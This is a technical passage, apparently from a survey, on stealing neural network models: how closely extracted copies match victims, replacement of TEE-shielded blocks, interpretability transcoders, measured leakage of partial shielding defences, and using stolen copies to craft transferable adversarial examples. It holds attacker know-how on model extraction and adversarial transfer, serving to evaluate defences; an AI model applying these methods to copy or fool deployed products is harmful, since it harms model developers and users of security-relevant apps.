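Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking High-Fidelity Learning*, blame the training procedure for low fidelity. Ordinary training can end at any weights that do the task well, and many different weights do, so a copy that starts from random weights usually reaches a different solution from the victim's. Xiao and colleagues call this "learning a task" and contrast it with "learning a model". As evidence, they gave a leading extraction method the victim's architecture, starting weights, training images and training settings, and the copy still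 agreed with the victim on only 94.25% of CIFAR test images.

They then changed how they train the copy. It starts from weights estimated from the victim's outputs, every layer is five times as wide, and training finishes with a pass over all the queries. The table shows their results for a Fashion-MNIST victim with 89.88% accuracy. DFME and MAZE are extraction methods that query the victim with artificial images, and ActiveThief uses pictures of handwritten characters.

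| Source of queries | Fidelity, ordinary training | Accuracy | Fidelity, changed training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial images (DFME) | 58.63% | 57.68% | 94.32% | 88.44% |
| Artificial images (MAZE) | 71.47% | 70.21% | 96.50% | 89.50% |
| Handwritten characters (ActiveThief) | 78.07% | 75.37% | 86.28% | 82.80% |

Xiao and colleagues reversed the usual test by training the copies on unusual inputs and measuring them on ordinary pictures of clothing. The copies did badly with ordinary training, and the change in training recovered most of the loss in the two cases with artificial images. The copy trained on handwritten characters was the best before the change and the worst after it.

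The best copy also imitates the victim much more closely than the copies discussed earlier. Its fidelity is 7 points higher than its accuracy, and the victim is wrong on 10.12% of test images. The identity in the section on definitions therefore implies that the copy repeated between 69% and 85% of the victim's mistakes, compared with at most 58% for the CIFAR-10 copy in that section.

That result also counts against Jagielski and colleagues' conclusion that even an attacker with the victim's exact training set could not exceed about 93.4% fidelity. Xiao and colleagues reached 96.5% on the same dataset, with a victim of about the same accuracy. Their attack used up to ten million queries, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but 93.4% seems to be a limit of one training procedure and not of learning in general.

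One of their published figures must be a misprint. For a victim that reads house numbers with 94.30% accuracy, they report a copy with 90.23% fidelity and 69.31% accuracy. Two models that agree on 90.23% of the inputs can't differ in accuracy by 25 points.

The theory behind their method builds on a theorem about the layer nearest the input. The theorem guarantees that some neuron in the copy will come to match a given neuron of the victim if training converges well and enough training inputs lie close to the victim neuron's switching point, on the side where a neuron of the copy is active. The theory estimates that the number of inputs required grows as $Q\,d^{3/2}$, where $d$ is the number of input entries and $Q$ is the number of neuron boundaries. With 1,000 entries, $d^{3/2}$ alone is about 32,000.

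### Training data from somewhere else

Someone rebuilding part of a network may have no access to the victim's training data, or to any data like it. Won, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021) measured how much this matters in *DeepFreeze*. They started with copies of small image classifiers that had lost up to 70% of the original accuracy because of errors in their weights, and repaired them by distillation from the victim's outputs. For this they used either a tenth of the original training set, or the same number or twice as many images from another dataset.

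The table shows how far the repaired copies' accuracy still fell short of the victim's, as a share of the victim's accuracy. Each figure is an average calculated from the published results for six architectures and two variants of the training method. The substitute images were handwritten letters for the digit classifiers and photographs from the STL-10 dataset for the CIFAR-10 classifiers.

| Victim's task | Original images | Same number of other images | Twice as many other images |
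|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 7.7% | 7.7% | 5.9% |

Won and colleagues' claim that the original data give the best results holds for the digits, where using letters instead left a gap about five times as large. For photographs, however, a different collection worked equally well, and doubling the number of images mattered more than using the original ones.

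They also tested a case that resembles a shielded block. Many products reuse a public network and retrain only its last layers, so an attacker only needs to recover those layers. For three such networks, the repaired copies lost between 2.9% and 9.8% of the victim's accuracy with the original images, and between 8.5% and 9.9% with STL-10. In five of the six comparisons, the two data sources gave results within about one percentage point of each other.

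All of these are accuracy figures on the victim's ordinary test images. Won and colleagues also measured agreement on adversarial examples for one CIFAR-10 classifier. A copy with very few weight errors, which needed no distillation, agreed with the victim on 97.66% of them. A copy that started with many errors and went through distillation agreed on 81.78% when the changes to the images were small and 89.20% when they were ten times larger. Similar copies of this architecture, repaired with STL-10 images, were only about 4% to 6% less accurate than the victim. Distillation restored most of the accuracy but moved the weights away from the victim's, which also changed how the copy behaved on altered images.

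Sakamoto and colleagues tested how the choice of training data affects the replacement of blocks in a language model. Their locked version of Qwen3-0.6B has long chains of thin layers in place of the ordinary feed-forward blocks. To see how hard the lock is to undo, they replaced the chains with randomly initialized feed-forward blocks, copied all the other weights, and trained the new blocks to reproduce the locked model's next-token probabilities. They did this with three collections of web text: Nemotron-CC, which they had used to make the lock, and a cleaned and a raw version of C4, a common public collection.

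After the same amount of computation, the recovered models had perplexities of 15.20 with Nemotron-CC, 15.70 with cleaned C4 and 16.05 with raw C4. The locked model's perplexity on Nemotron-CC is about 14.9. Compared with the Nemotron-CC model, the cleaned C4 model gives the actual next token a probability about 3% lower on average, and the raw C4 model about 5% lower. All three models were still improving when training stopped, but the differences held at every amount of computation shown.

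Sakamoto and colleagues conclude that recovery is more efficient with text close to the text used for the lock. This modest conclusion seems right, but the experiment favours the Nemotron-CC model because the test text also came from Nemotron-CC. The experiment doesn't show whether that model would also do better on C4 text, or whether each model does best on the kind of text it was trained on. Someone who records a product in ordinary use has the same advantage as the Nemotron-CC model, provided the copy will serve the same kind of user.

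After regression alone, the locked model had a perplexity of 182 on WikiText, against 21.5 for the original. A short run of distillation, still on web text with no encyclopaedia collection, lowered it to 26.9 and added about 9% to the total computation. Most of the damage therefore seems to have come from small block errors compounding, rather than from recordings that left the blocks undetermined on encyclopaedia articles. Web text was enough to correct those errors.

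Even the models that Sakamoto and colleagues trained and locked on the same text lost some performance. At 1.7 billion parameters, WikiText perplexity rose from 18.2 to between 19.0 and 19.4 with all eight designs they tried for the replacement blocks. Two models with equal perplexity may still predict different next tokens.

### Replacement layers that people can read

Interpretability researchers, who study how networks reach their answers, also train replacement blocks. The neurons of a feed-forward block are hard to interpret because each one usually responds to many unrelated things. A *transcoder* learns to produce the block's output from the same input, using a much larger middle layer in which only a few units, called features, are active at a time. Training it is regression on paired activations, with the added condition that few features are active. Because the researchers also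 have the original block, they can directly measure how closely the transcoder matches it.

*Circuit Tracing*, by the AI company Anthropic, uses a variant called a cross-layer transcoder to stand in for the feed-forward blocks of an 18-layer language model. Its features read from one layer and can write to the output of that layer and every later one. If $a_\ell$ is the list of feature values at layer $\ell$, the replacement for the feed-forward output at layer $\ell'$ is

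$$\hat{y}_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} W^{\ell\to\ell'} a_\ell$$

where $W^{\ell\to\ell'}$ is the table of weights that carries features from layer $\ell$ to layer $\ell'$.

How closely a model built this way matches the original depends on what else the researchers hold fixed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that when the reconstructions replace the activations completely, the most likely next token matches the original's on only about 50% of prompts from the Pile, a large collection of ordinary text. Researchers therefore often work with a "local" version for a single prompt. They keep the original's attention patterns and normalisation from that prompt, and add to each layer the difference between the true output and the reconstruction. This correction guarantees an exact match on that prompt, even for a transcoder that always returns zeros,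 so the match is no evidence of agreement on any other prompt.

Some replacement models agree with the original much more than 50% of the time. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement model for a language model with 0.6 billion parameters chose the same next token as the original in 98.7% of cases, using 50 prompts for each stage of the task under study. The choice of prompts may explain much of the difference. In ordinary text, several next words are often almost equally likely, so a small error can change the top choice. When a prompt has one clear answer, it takes a larger error to do so. The two figures also come from different models and different transcoders, so the difference can't be attributed to the prompts alone with certainty.

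Position in the network seems to matter here too. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) tests replacements in an image model, ViT-B/32. Replacing late layers kept its classification results close to the original's, but replacing all layers across all parts of the image made them worse. Similarly, in most of Huang and colleagues' language models, copies with a substitute early layer did worst.

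For models that don't choose from a list of answers, the researcher has to decide what counts as a match. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaces all 32 feed-forward blocks of FLUX.1 [schnell], an image generator, with transcoders, without adding corrections. Over 512 prompts, the new model kept the composition, object placement and style of the original's images, but changed textures, small objects and sharp edges. A rule requiring identical pixels would have counted every image as a mismatch, but this level of agreement is enough for the paper's purpose of studying how the generator works.

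All of these tests run the replacement model on ordinary prompts. Comparing Jacobians also tests its behavior slightly away from the recorded activations. The *Jacobian* of a block is a table of how much each output entry changes when each input entry changes slightly. A replacement can return the right output for every recorded activation and still have the wrong Jacobian. In the $y = 2a + b$ example from the previous section, the Jacobian is the row of weights. The rows (1.5, 1.5) and (0, 3) both fit every recording, but their cosine similarities with the true row (2, 1) are about 0.95 and 0.45, where 1 means that two rows point in the same direction.

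*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measures how closely the Jacobians of six published transcoders align with those of the blocks they replace. The transcoders are for Gemma 3, Google's family of open language models, at sizes of 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The benchmark is the original block with only some of its neurons kept. In late layers, the transcoders' alignment was 0.1 to 0.2 lower than the benchmark's. Nearly all of their alignment came from features that closely resemble the original block's neurons. The remaining features contributed only about 0.1 in most layers, even though they also help to reconstruct the output. Reconstructing recorded outputs well therefore doesn't guarantee that a transcoder responds correctly to small changes in its input.

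Transcoders are a harsh test of replacement blocks in one respect, because they limit how many units are active. Someone copying a shielded block has no reason to impose that limit, so an ordinary replacement should fit better. Among these experiments, the Jacobian result is still the most direct evidence about how blocks behave on perturbed activations, but it covers only infinitesimal changes.

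### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies trains a replacement for one block on recorded activations and then measures how often the complete network agrees with the original on ordinary, altered and unrelated inputs. Jagielski and colleagues tested all three kinds of input but copied the whole classifier. Sakamoto and colleagues replaced blocks but measured perplexity on text and task scores on ordinary benchmarks instead of agreement.

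A developer could run this experiment on its own model, because it has the true weights and can compute the block error on any activation. It would need to test blocks of different depths and positions, since the theory's predictions differ for one layer and for several. It would also need to train several replacements of each block from different random starts, to tell whether errors arise because the recordings don't determine the block or because training fails to find a match. If the replacements agree with one another and with the victim, the recordings probably determined the block on those inputs. If they all match the recordings but disagree with one another on altered images, the recordings left the block undetermined on those images. If they don't match even the recordings, as happened with the student networks of Stanton and colleagues, the problem is the training.

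## When task accuracy is enough to copy a product

Someone who wants a free plant identifier may not care how the missing single-block experiment would turn out, because a copy can disagree with the original on noise and altered images and still identify plants accurately enough to be sold as a product.

### The argument from ordinary use

The case for task accuracy as the thief's criterion has three premises:

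1. A product's value lies in its answers to the inputs that its users send.
2. A replacement block trained on recordings of ordinary use does well on those inputs.
3. Users seldom send anything else, so errors elsewhere rarely cost the thief anything.

If all three hold, the thief needs high task accuracy on the deployment distribution and nothing more. We can test them more easily by writing down the average cost of the copy's mistakes per input:

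$$\text{Cost} = \sum_x s(x)\,c(x)\,e(x)$$

Here $s(x)$ is the share of customers' inputs that are $x$, $c(x)$ is what a wrong answer to $x$ costs the thief, and $e(x)$ is 1 if the copy gets $x$ wrong and 0 otherwise. If every mistake costs the same, the total cost is proportional to the copy's error rate, so the thief only needs to measure accuracy. The victim's answers don't appear in the formula. For a plant app, the copy's mistakes on chest X-rays add nothing to the cost, because customers don't send them.

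Whether Premise 2 holds depends on how the thief trains. For example, the smallest locked Qwen3 model matched the original model's perplexity on the fitting text only after distillation.

### Drift and rare, expensive mistakes

A copy's accuracy can drop if the thief's customers send a different mix of photographs from the person who made the recordings, just as the moth watchers' night shots lowered its fidelity. Suppose the original and the copy both identify 95% of garden plants, but the original identifies 90% of wild plants and the copy only 60%. If 90% of the photographs show garden plants, the copy's overall accuracy is 3 points lower than the original's. If the thief sells the copy to hikers, and 80% of their photographs show wild plants, it is 24 points lower.

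This is a real objection to premise 2, but a thief can often deal with it. A thief who still has the original device can record how it handles the new kind of photograph and train the copy again. The thief could also use labelled photographs of wild plants from elsewhere, since the aim is to identify the plant correctly. Drift therefore adds recurring work, as do the developer's updates, because the copy stays at the version the thief recorded.

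Rare, expensive mistakes are a problem for premise 3 because they can make accuracy a poor guide to what a copy's errors cost. A copy loses almost no accuracy by missing the deadly fungus, which turns up in one photograph in a million. Suppose an ordinary mistake costs the thief one cent in lost business, and a poisoning leads to a claim for $100,000. Over a million photographs, a copy whose accuracy is five percentage points lower than the original's loses an extra $500 from ordinary mistakes and $100,000 from missing the one fungus.

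Whether this worries the thief depends on who pays. A rival company that can be found and sued would have to pay the claim. Someone who sells the copy anonymously might never hear about the poisoning, so $c(x)$ stays small for the thief even though the harm to the customer is very large. The argument can then be right about what the thief needs but badly wrong about what the customers need.

A thief who wants accuracy can also easily add labelled fungus photographs from a field guide to the training data, because the correct label is the same whatever its source. Fidelity requires matching the victim model's outputs, which the thief can get only from that model.

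### Users who want a wrong answer

Premise 3 is false if some users are trying to make the product fail. The 24 Android apps that Zhang and colleagues checked cover eight tasks. Users gain nothing from a wrong answer in tasks such as reading handwriting or transcribing speech, but the eight also include face recognition and liveness detection, which checks that the camera is looking at a live person, not a printed photograph. Someone trying to get into another person's account will search for inputs that the app gets wrong and then send only those. In the formula, this concentrates $s(x)$ on inputs where $e(x)$ is 1.

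A copied liveness detector with 99% accuracy on ordinary selfies may therefore be useless if one trick with a printed photograph fools it every time. The original may have similar weaknesses, so the thief only needs a copy that is no easier to fool than the original. Neither accuracy nor fidelity on ordinary selfies measures how easily the copy can be fooled.

### Products with no single accuracy score

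A plant identifier has one task, but users can give a general language model any task they think of, so a single accuracy figure for it depends heavily on which tests are included. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, the copy of Llama2-70B kept about 99% of the victim's score on one benchmark and about 40% on another.

An average over such results can make a defence look better than it is, because the thief can choose to sell the copy only for the tasks it does well. A copy that is very bad at factual questions might still make a good product for sorting customer emails. To protect the model against this thief, a defence has to work even on the task where the copy does best.

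Many requests to a language model also have no single correct answer. Two good cover letters can differ in every sentence, so counting correct or identical answers won't work. The thief could instead show people the copy's letter beside the original's and ask which they prefer. This test is closer to task accuracy than to fidelity, because people may prefer the copy's letter. Many of the accuracy figures reported for stolen language models come from classification tests, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, and are weak evidence of how well a copy writes cover letters.

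### A thief who wanted good answers

The 2019 attack by Jagielski and colleagues on a classifier trained with a billion Instagram pictures is still a very clear example of model theft judged by task accuracy. The attacker had the public ImageNet pictures without their labels, used the victim model to label some or all of them, and trained a standard network (ResNet-v2-200) on the victim's outputs. Jagielski and colleagues counted the attack as a success if the copy was more accurate than the same network trained on ImageNet's own labels, whether or not it reproduced the victim's mistakes.

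The table gives the share of test pictures for which the correct answer was among the network's top five guesses. The victim scored 97.2%. In the middle row, the network also learned from the other 90% of the pictures, using a training method that needs no labels.

| Pictures with labels | Trained on ImageNet's labels | Trained on the victim's answers |
|---|---|---|
| About 130,000 | 83.50% | 84.81% |
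| About 130,000, plus the rest unlabelled | 85.10% | 86.17% |
| About 1.3 million | 93.70% | 94.26% |

The victim's answers helped each time, by 0.56 to 1.31 points. (The paper's text gives the first row's gain as 1.9 points, perhaps because it counts only first guesses.) Jagielski and colleagues point out that the field was then improving by about one point a year on ImageNet, so a thief might well want gains of this size.

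But no copy came close to the victim. Counting only first guesses, the best one for which they report a figure scored 64.5%, against 62.5% for the matching network trained on ImageNet's labels and 84.2% for the victim. The attack succeeded because the thief ended up better off than without the victim. A stricter test asks whether the copy is nearly as good as the product. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, use the stricter one. Their attacker wins if

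$$\text{Accuracy}(C) \ge \text{Accuracy}(V) - \delta$$

where $\delta$ is a tolerance fixed in advance. With a tolerance of two points, every copy in the table would fail.

The same experiment shows that fidelity can be high without any copying. The network trained on all of ImageNet's own labels never saw the victim's answers, and its top-five fidelity to the victim was 95.11%. Training on the victim's answers raised it to 96.24%, so nearly all of the agreement came from two good networks doing the same task.

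### What a thief could do anyway

A copy's high accuracy therefore means little until we know what the thief could have achieved without stealing the model. Suppose the plant app gets 90% of photographs right and a copy gets 88%, so the copy keeps 98% of the victim's accuracy. If a free public model already gets 85%, the theft gained three of the five points that separate the public model from the product. If the public model gets 88%, the theft gained no accuracy.

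The correction for guessing that was applied to the distillation ratio works here too, with the baseline's accuracy $b$ in place of the guessing score. If $p$ is the victim's accuracy and $q$ the copy's, the share of the available gain that the thief captured is

$$G = \frac{q - b}{p - b}$$

In the plant example, $G$ is 60% with the weaker public model and zero with the stronger one. For the billion-image classifier, with training on ImageNet's labels as the baseline, $G$ is about 10% in the top row of the table and 16% in the bottom row. The thief's classifier was better than the baseline but gained only a small part of the accuracy that the billion images had added.

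This kind of baseline measures what the thief gains from any access to the victim. The black-box baseline, which measures what the thief gains from the exposed weights or activations, matters more to a developer deciding which layers to shield. If a thief can get a good copy from the final answers alone, even perfect shielding of every layer won't prevent the theft.

An attacker can copy much of a product's accuracy using few of its answers. In Jagielski and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the attacker asked the victim model about only 250 images. Ordinary training on those answers gave a copy with 53.35% accuracy. A method that also learned from the remaining images without labels reached 87.98%, compared with the victim's 95.75%. On photographed house numbers, the same method reached 95.82% with 250 answers, compared with the victim's 97.36%. The attacker had the advantage of using the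 victim's own training images, though without their labels. Still, the results show that much of a copy's accuracy can come from images the attacker never asked the victim about.

Baselines also differ between tests, which makes ratios hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues tried their attack on BART, a language model, using three two-option tests. The baseline, a thief who saw only the model's final answers, scored 50.92% on judging the sentiment of film reviews, 68.87% on recognising paraphrases and 48.38% on whether one sentence follows from another. About two-thirds of the pairs in the paraphrase test are paraphrases, so a copy that always answered "paraphrase" would do about as well as the thief did there. A completely unprotected model scored 92.55%, 85.05% and 66.79%. On average that is only 1.45 times the baseline, because guessing gets at least half the answers right.

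### Five partial shields measured against the baseline

Most of Zhang and colleagues' 2023 experiments used image classifiers. They tested one published design for each of the five ways of splitting a network, on 12 model-dataset pairs that combined three architectures (AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16) with four datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and a set of faces). They limited the thief's queries to the victim model to less than 1% of the number of training images.

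The thief had a public network, the exposed weights and the victim's answer labels, but no paired activations from the two sides of the shielded block, so the results measure how much the exposed layers reveal. A thief who also had those activations should do at least as well.

The ratios in the table are the published averages. The accuracies and the values of $G$ come from averaging the published results for the 12 pairs, using the unprotected network's accuracy as $p$.

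| Design | What the TEE holds | Copy's accuracy | Times the baseline | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything shielded (baseline) | Whole network | 24.3% | 1.00 | 0% |
| TEESlice | Small private parts and non-linear steps | 29.1% | 1.23 | 8% |
| SOTER | A random 20% of layers | 73.1% | 3.76 | 82% |
| Magnitude | Largest 1% of weights and ReLU layers | 76.0% | 3.91 | 86% |
| DarkneTZ | Last layer | 78.4% | 3.92 | 90% |
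| Serdab | First four layers | 78.8% | 4.03 | 91% |
| ShadowNet | ReLU layers, with other weights disguised | 78.2% | 4.28 | 90% |
| Nothing shielded | Nothing | 84.2% | 4.28 | 100% |

With any of the five partial designs, the thief still gets more than four-fifths of what they would get with no protection. The published ratio for ShadowNet seems to be a mistake, since its 12 published accuracies give an average ratio of 3.98, while the other designs' accuracies reproduce their published ratios. Correcting it doesn't change the overall finding. In an extended version of the study, Li and colleagues give ratios between 3.85 and 4.56 for the existing designs and 4.57 for no protection.

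The figure of about four times the baseline is harder to interpret, because the baseline is very weak. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, Zhang and colleagues' black-box thief started from a public network and reached between 14.62% and 24.38% with up to 500 answers. Jagielski and colleagues' attacker got 53% from 250 answers with ordinary training, and 88% by also using unlabelled images. Their victims returned full lists of probabilities, which carry more information than labels, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Against an 88% baseline, even an unprotected ResNet18 would score only 1.09 times as much. The ratios therefore overstate how much a capable thief gains from the exposed layers. The comparison between the partial designs and no protection is the stronger result because it doesn't depend on the baseline.

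The protection each design gave also varied from case to case. In further tests on ResNet34, the design that hides the largest weights limited the copy's accuracy to 14.31% on CIFAR-10, close to the baseline of 12.07%, and to the baseline on the face dataset. On CIFAR-100, the copy reached 74.68% against the same design, compared with 80.85% when the network was unprotected.

Developers usually train all of a public network further on private data, so every layer ends up containing something they want to hide. TEESlice, which Zhang and colleagues designed themselves, leaves the public network unchanged, trains small additional pieces on the private data and keeps all of those pieces in the TEE. The exposed weights are then ones that the thief could have downloaded for free. On average, TEESlice does 4.95% of its arithmetic inside the TEE. The four adjustable designs needed between 82% and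 95% to hold theft to the baseline by hiding more of an ordinary network.

TEESlice's average of 1.23 comes from 12 cases that range from 0.71 to 2.11. In four of them the thief did worse than when everything was hidden, which can only be due to chance or a poor choice of architecture for the copy. Zhang and colleagues also let the thief assume two other architectures. Taking the most successful of the three in each case raises the average to 1.47, though a black-box thief could also try several architectures and keep the best. When they increased the number of answers to as many as 30,000, the difference between TEESlice and full shielding was not statistically significant ($p = 0.81$). Such a test can miss a small difference but would probably have detected a large one.

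### Whether the other measures agree

Zhang and colleagues measure theft mainly by accuracy and report fidelity and transferability in an appendix. They say the appendix results are consistent with those for accuracy, and on the main question they are. Average fidelity over the same 12 cases was 25% for the baseline, 30% for TEESlice and between 78% and 90% for the five partial designs.

Fidelity changes the order among the weakest designs. By accuracy, DarkneTZ, Serdab and ShadowNet are within one point of one another. By fidelity, ShadowNet is the worst at 90%, followed by Serdab at 87% and DarkneTZ at 86%. A developer worried about a rival selling a drop-in replacement would want to know about this difference, which accuracy, the headline measure, doesn't show.

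An individual copy can also nearly match the victim's accuracy and still disagree with it on many inputs. With Serdab protecting a VGG16 network on CIFAR-100, the stolen copy had 72.19% accuracy and the victim 73.03%, but they disagreed on 11% of the test images. A thief who wants a general image classifier has succeeded, because the copy's mistakes, though different, do no more harm than the victim's.

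The transferability results mostly agree too, but they are of limited use. The Serdab column is identical to the fidelity column, presumably because of a copying error. For the other four partial designs, transferability was above 90% in 44 of the 48 results, so it does little to distinguish them. With TEESlice it was never above 26%, about the same as the highest baseline result.

### Disguised weights in 2026

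More recent defences often run most of the arithmetic on the GPU with disguised weights and have the TEE correct the results. The designers of one such defence, ArrowCloak (2025), reported that it held their own attack to near the black-box level. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, August 2026) reported copies made from ArrowCloak's disguised weights and the public model that the victim started from, without any answers from the victim or paired activations.

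For three classifiers, one for images and two for text, the copies agreed with their victims on 94.39% to 99.54% of test inputs. Their accuracy differed from the victims' by at most 1.59 percentage points, although 94.39% agreement would allow a gap of up to 5.61 points. With a tolerance of two points, all three classifiers would count as stolen under Zhou and colleagues' definition. A fourth copy, of a model that divides images into regions, reached 98.35% output agreement.

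Liu, Ouyang and colleagues also strengthened the disguise on a text model that judges whether film reviews are positive. Agreement fell from 95.53% at the weakest setting they tried to 48.05% at the strongest. With two possible answers, 48% is no better than chance, so the copy was useless by any criterion. At that setting, the attack still matched 99.98% of the disguised groups of weights to the right groups in the public model. An attack can therefore recover a network's internal arrangement almost perfectly and completely fail to reproduce what the network does, which is a good reason to measure the copy's answers.

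Zhou and colleagues, writing a month later, also broke ArrowCloak and several other published defences. They proposed a stronger disguise and tested it on four models, including two small Qwen2.5 language models. Copies stolen despite the new defence were, on average, only as accurate as the black-box reference. They call the copies they made from the earlier defences "high-fidelity", but they define a successful theft only by task accuracy, so a copy could meet the definition while making different mistakes from the victim.

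They say they don't claim universal security for their own defence, which they tested only against the attack they had already built, without adapting that attack to the new disguise. An average can also hide a model that leaks. TEESlice averaged 1.23 times the baseline but reached more than twice the baseline on one pair. Caution is especially reasonable here because ArrowCloak had passed the same kind of test a year earlier, against its own designers' attack.

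## Preparing adversarial examples on the copy

The accuracy tests in the previous section measure whether a copy is worth selling, but an attacker may instead want to use the copy to fool the original app. An attacker who has a network's weights can fairly easily find a slight change to a photograph that makes the network answer wrongly. Shielding a block hides some of those weights, so the attacker makes the altered photographs on the copy and hopes that they also fool the victim model.

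Most methods for making such photographs use the *input gradient*, a list with one number for each entry of the input. Each number is the rate at which the model's error grows as that entry increases, so the list gives the direction in which a small change raises the error most. For this purpose, the copy's gradient has to resemble the victim's near ordinary inputs. Functional equivalence would be enough, but the attacker needs neither that nor top task accuracy.

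### Four photographs and three copies

Suppose each photograph consists of two numbers, $u$ and $v$, which are always equal in ordinary use. The victim labels a photograph "mint" when $u$ is above 0 and "nettle" otherwise. It correctly labels all four test photographs, (2, 2), (1, 1), (−1, −1) and (−2, −2). An attacker moves the photograph (2, 2) a distance of 2.5 straight towards the copy's boundary, the line where the copy's label changes.

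| Copy | Answers "mint" when | Agreement on the four photographs | Altered photograph | Victim's answer to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $v > 0$ | 4 of 4 | (2, −0.5) | mint |
| B | $u > 0$ and $v < 10$ | 4 of 4 | (−0.5, 2) | nettle |
| C | $u > 1.5$ | 3 of 4 | (−0.5, 2) | nettle |

Copy A has perfect accuracy and perfect fidelity on the test photographs, but its boundary lies at right angles to the victim's, so the altered photograph fools only the copy. As with the recordings in which $a$ equals $b$, testing on more photographs of the same kind would not reveal the difference between the boundaries.

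Copy B is not equivalent to the victim. They classify (5, 20) differently, for example, but that point is far from any ordinary photograph, and near ordinary photographs they share a boundary. Copy C is the least accurate, since it classifies (1, 1) as a nettle, but it still works for preparing adversarial examples because its boundary runs parallel to the victim's. The change must be large enough to cross both boundaries. Moving (2, 2) by only 1, to (1, 2), crosses C's boundary but not the victim's.

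### How much of the damage carries over

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, give the general version of this picture. Let $g$ be the victim's input gradient at some photograph, and let $\theta$ be the angle between $g$ and the copy's gradient. A small change of length $\varepsilon$ in the copy's worst direction has this effect on the victim:

$$\text{rise in the victim's error} \approx \varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert \cos\theta$$

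An attacker with the victim's own gradient would raise the loss by $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert$ to first order, so $\cos\theta$ is the fraction of that increase the attacker gets by using the copy's gradient instead. This fraction is 0 for copy A and 1 for copies B and C.

Demontis and colleagues identify three things that decide whether an attack carries over: the angle between the copy's gradient and the victim's, the size of the victim's gradient, and how irregularly the copy's error changes with the input. The second depends only on the victim, and a network whose error rises steeply is easy to fool from almost any copy. The third matters because an attack prepared on a very irregular copy can exploit a peculiarity that the victim doesn't share. In tests on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, with classifiers from simple linear models to neural networks, simpler models usually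 made better stand-ins. An attacker may therefore do better with a smooth copy whose slopes are roughly right than with a more detailed copy that gets some details wrong.

The copy's gradients also have to stay similar to the victim's throughout the attack. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) describes differences between input gradients as the main obstacle to transfer, and finds that the two models' gradients may become less similar as the attack proceeds. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) compares models by how often they agree and by the angle between their gradients, and calls the angle crucial because the attack uses gradients.

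In a partly shielded network, the attacker already has most of the gradient. For the four-layer example, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x L = J_P^{\top}\, J_f^{\top}\, d$$

where $J_P$ is the Jacobian of layers 1 and 2, $J_f$ is the Jacobian of the shielded layer, and $d$ lists how fast the error grows with each entry of $a^3$. The owner can calculate $J_P$ and $d$ exactly, because they depend only on exposed layers and visible activations. Only $J_f$ has to come from the replacement block.

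An error in $J_f$ matters only for changes in $a^2$ that altering the image can cause. In the example of the block that computes $2a + b$ and was recorded only where $a$ and $b$ are equal, the error does no harm if every change to the image moves $a$ and $b$ together. If an altered image can move them separately, and equally easily, the share of the damage that carries over equals the cosine similarity given earlier, about 95% for the weights (1.5, 1.5) and 45% for (0, 3). The weights (−5, 8) also fit every recording, but an attack built with them would push the victim's output slightly in the wrong direction.

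### Whether ordinary recordings are enough

The case for thinking that recordings of ordinary use are enough to prepare an attack has three premises:

1. A photograph altered on the copy will fool the victim if the two gradients point in roughly the same direction near the original photograph.
2. A replacement block fitted to ordinary activations behaves like the shielded block near those activations.
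3. Adversarial examples stay near ordinary inputs.

Premise 1 is well supported, but premise 2 is doubtful because a block can reproduce recorded outputs well even when its slopes are partly wrong, as happened with the Gemma 3 transcoders.

Premise 3 is true of the individual pixels but rather misleading otherwise. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 numbers, and an attack that shifts each one slightly in its most harmful direction combines 3,072 small effects. Ordinary photographs don't contain such a pattern, so the altered image is off-distribution even if a person can't see the difference. The retrained clothing classifiers agreed on 93% of test images but 67% of altered ones, which is evidence against easy transfer.

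That evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because Jagielski and colleagues made the altered images on the victim, not on the copies. Agreement between the models also doesn't show that an attack transfers, since both may still correctly answer "mint" for an altered photograph of mint. An attack can also succeed when the models disagree, for example if the copy answers "nettle" and the victim answers "basil".

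A more serious problem with the argument is that an attacker may not need a copy at all. Adversarial examples made on one model often fool models that are not copies of it. Demontis and colleagues study attackers who cannot query the victim and instead train their own model on similar data and attack that. If 60% of the adversarial photographs made on a copy fool the victim, but 55% of those made on a free public model do too, the attacker has gained little from the theft.

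### Measuring transferability

Papernot and colleagues were the first to steal a model for this purpose, according to Oliynyk and colleagues. They trained a substitute on the victim's answers and used it to prepare adversarial examples. The usual measure of success is transferability, which can be written as

$$\text{Transferability} = \frac{\text{altered inputs that fool both copy and victim}}{\text{altered inputs that fool the copy}}$$

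Measuring accuracy and fidelity requires only a test set, but transferability also depends on how the researcher alters the inputs. Oliynyk and colleagues collected transferability scores from 12 papers. Some of these papers alter inputs with one step along the gradient, some with many small steps, and some use both methods. The largest permitted change ranges from 0.01 in one paper to 0.90 in another. Larger changes make transfer easier, and Oliynyk and colleagues warn that the size of the change may affect the score more than the quality of the theft does.

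The largest limits in that range are a poor test of copying. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and each may change by 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture into the same uniform grey. Any classifier will get most of these grey images wrong, whether or not it is related to the victim. Two of the 12 papers include limits of 0.5 or more.

The formula also doesn't account for how many altered inputs fooled the copy. If 10 of 1,000 altered inputs fool one copy and all 10 also fool the victim, that copy scores 100%. If 900 fool another copy and 600 of those also fool the victim, that copy scores 67% but is far more useful to an attacker.

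Oliynyk and colleagues still consider transferability a valid measure of how similar two models are near their decision boundaries, which accuracy and fidelity on ordinary inputs largely do not measure. A report of a transferability score should include the attack method, the size of the change to the inputs, and a public model's score under the same conditions.

### Transfer from partly shielded models

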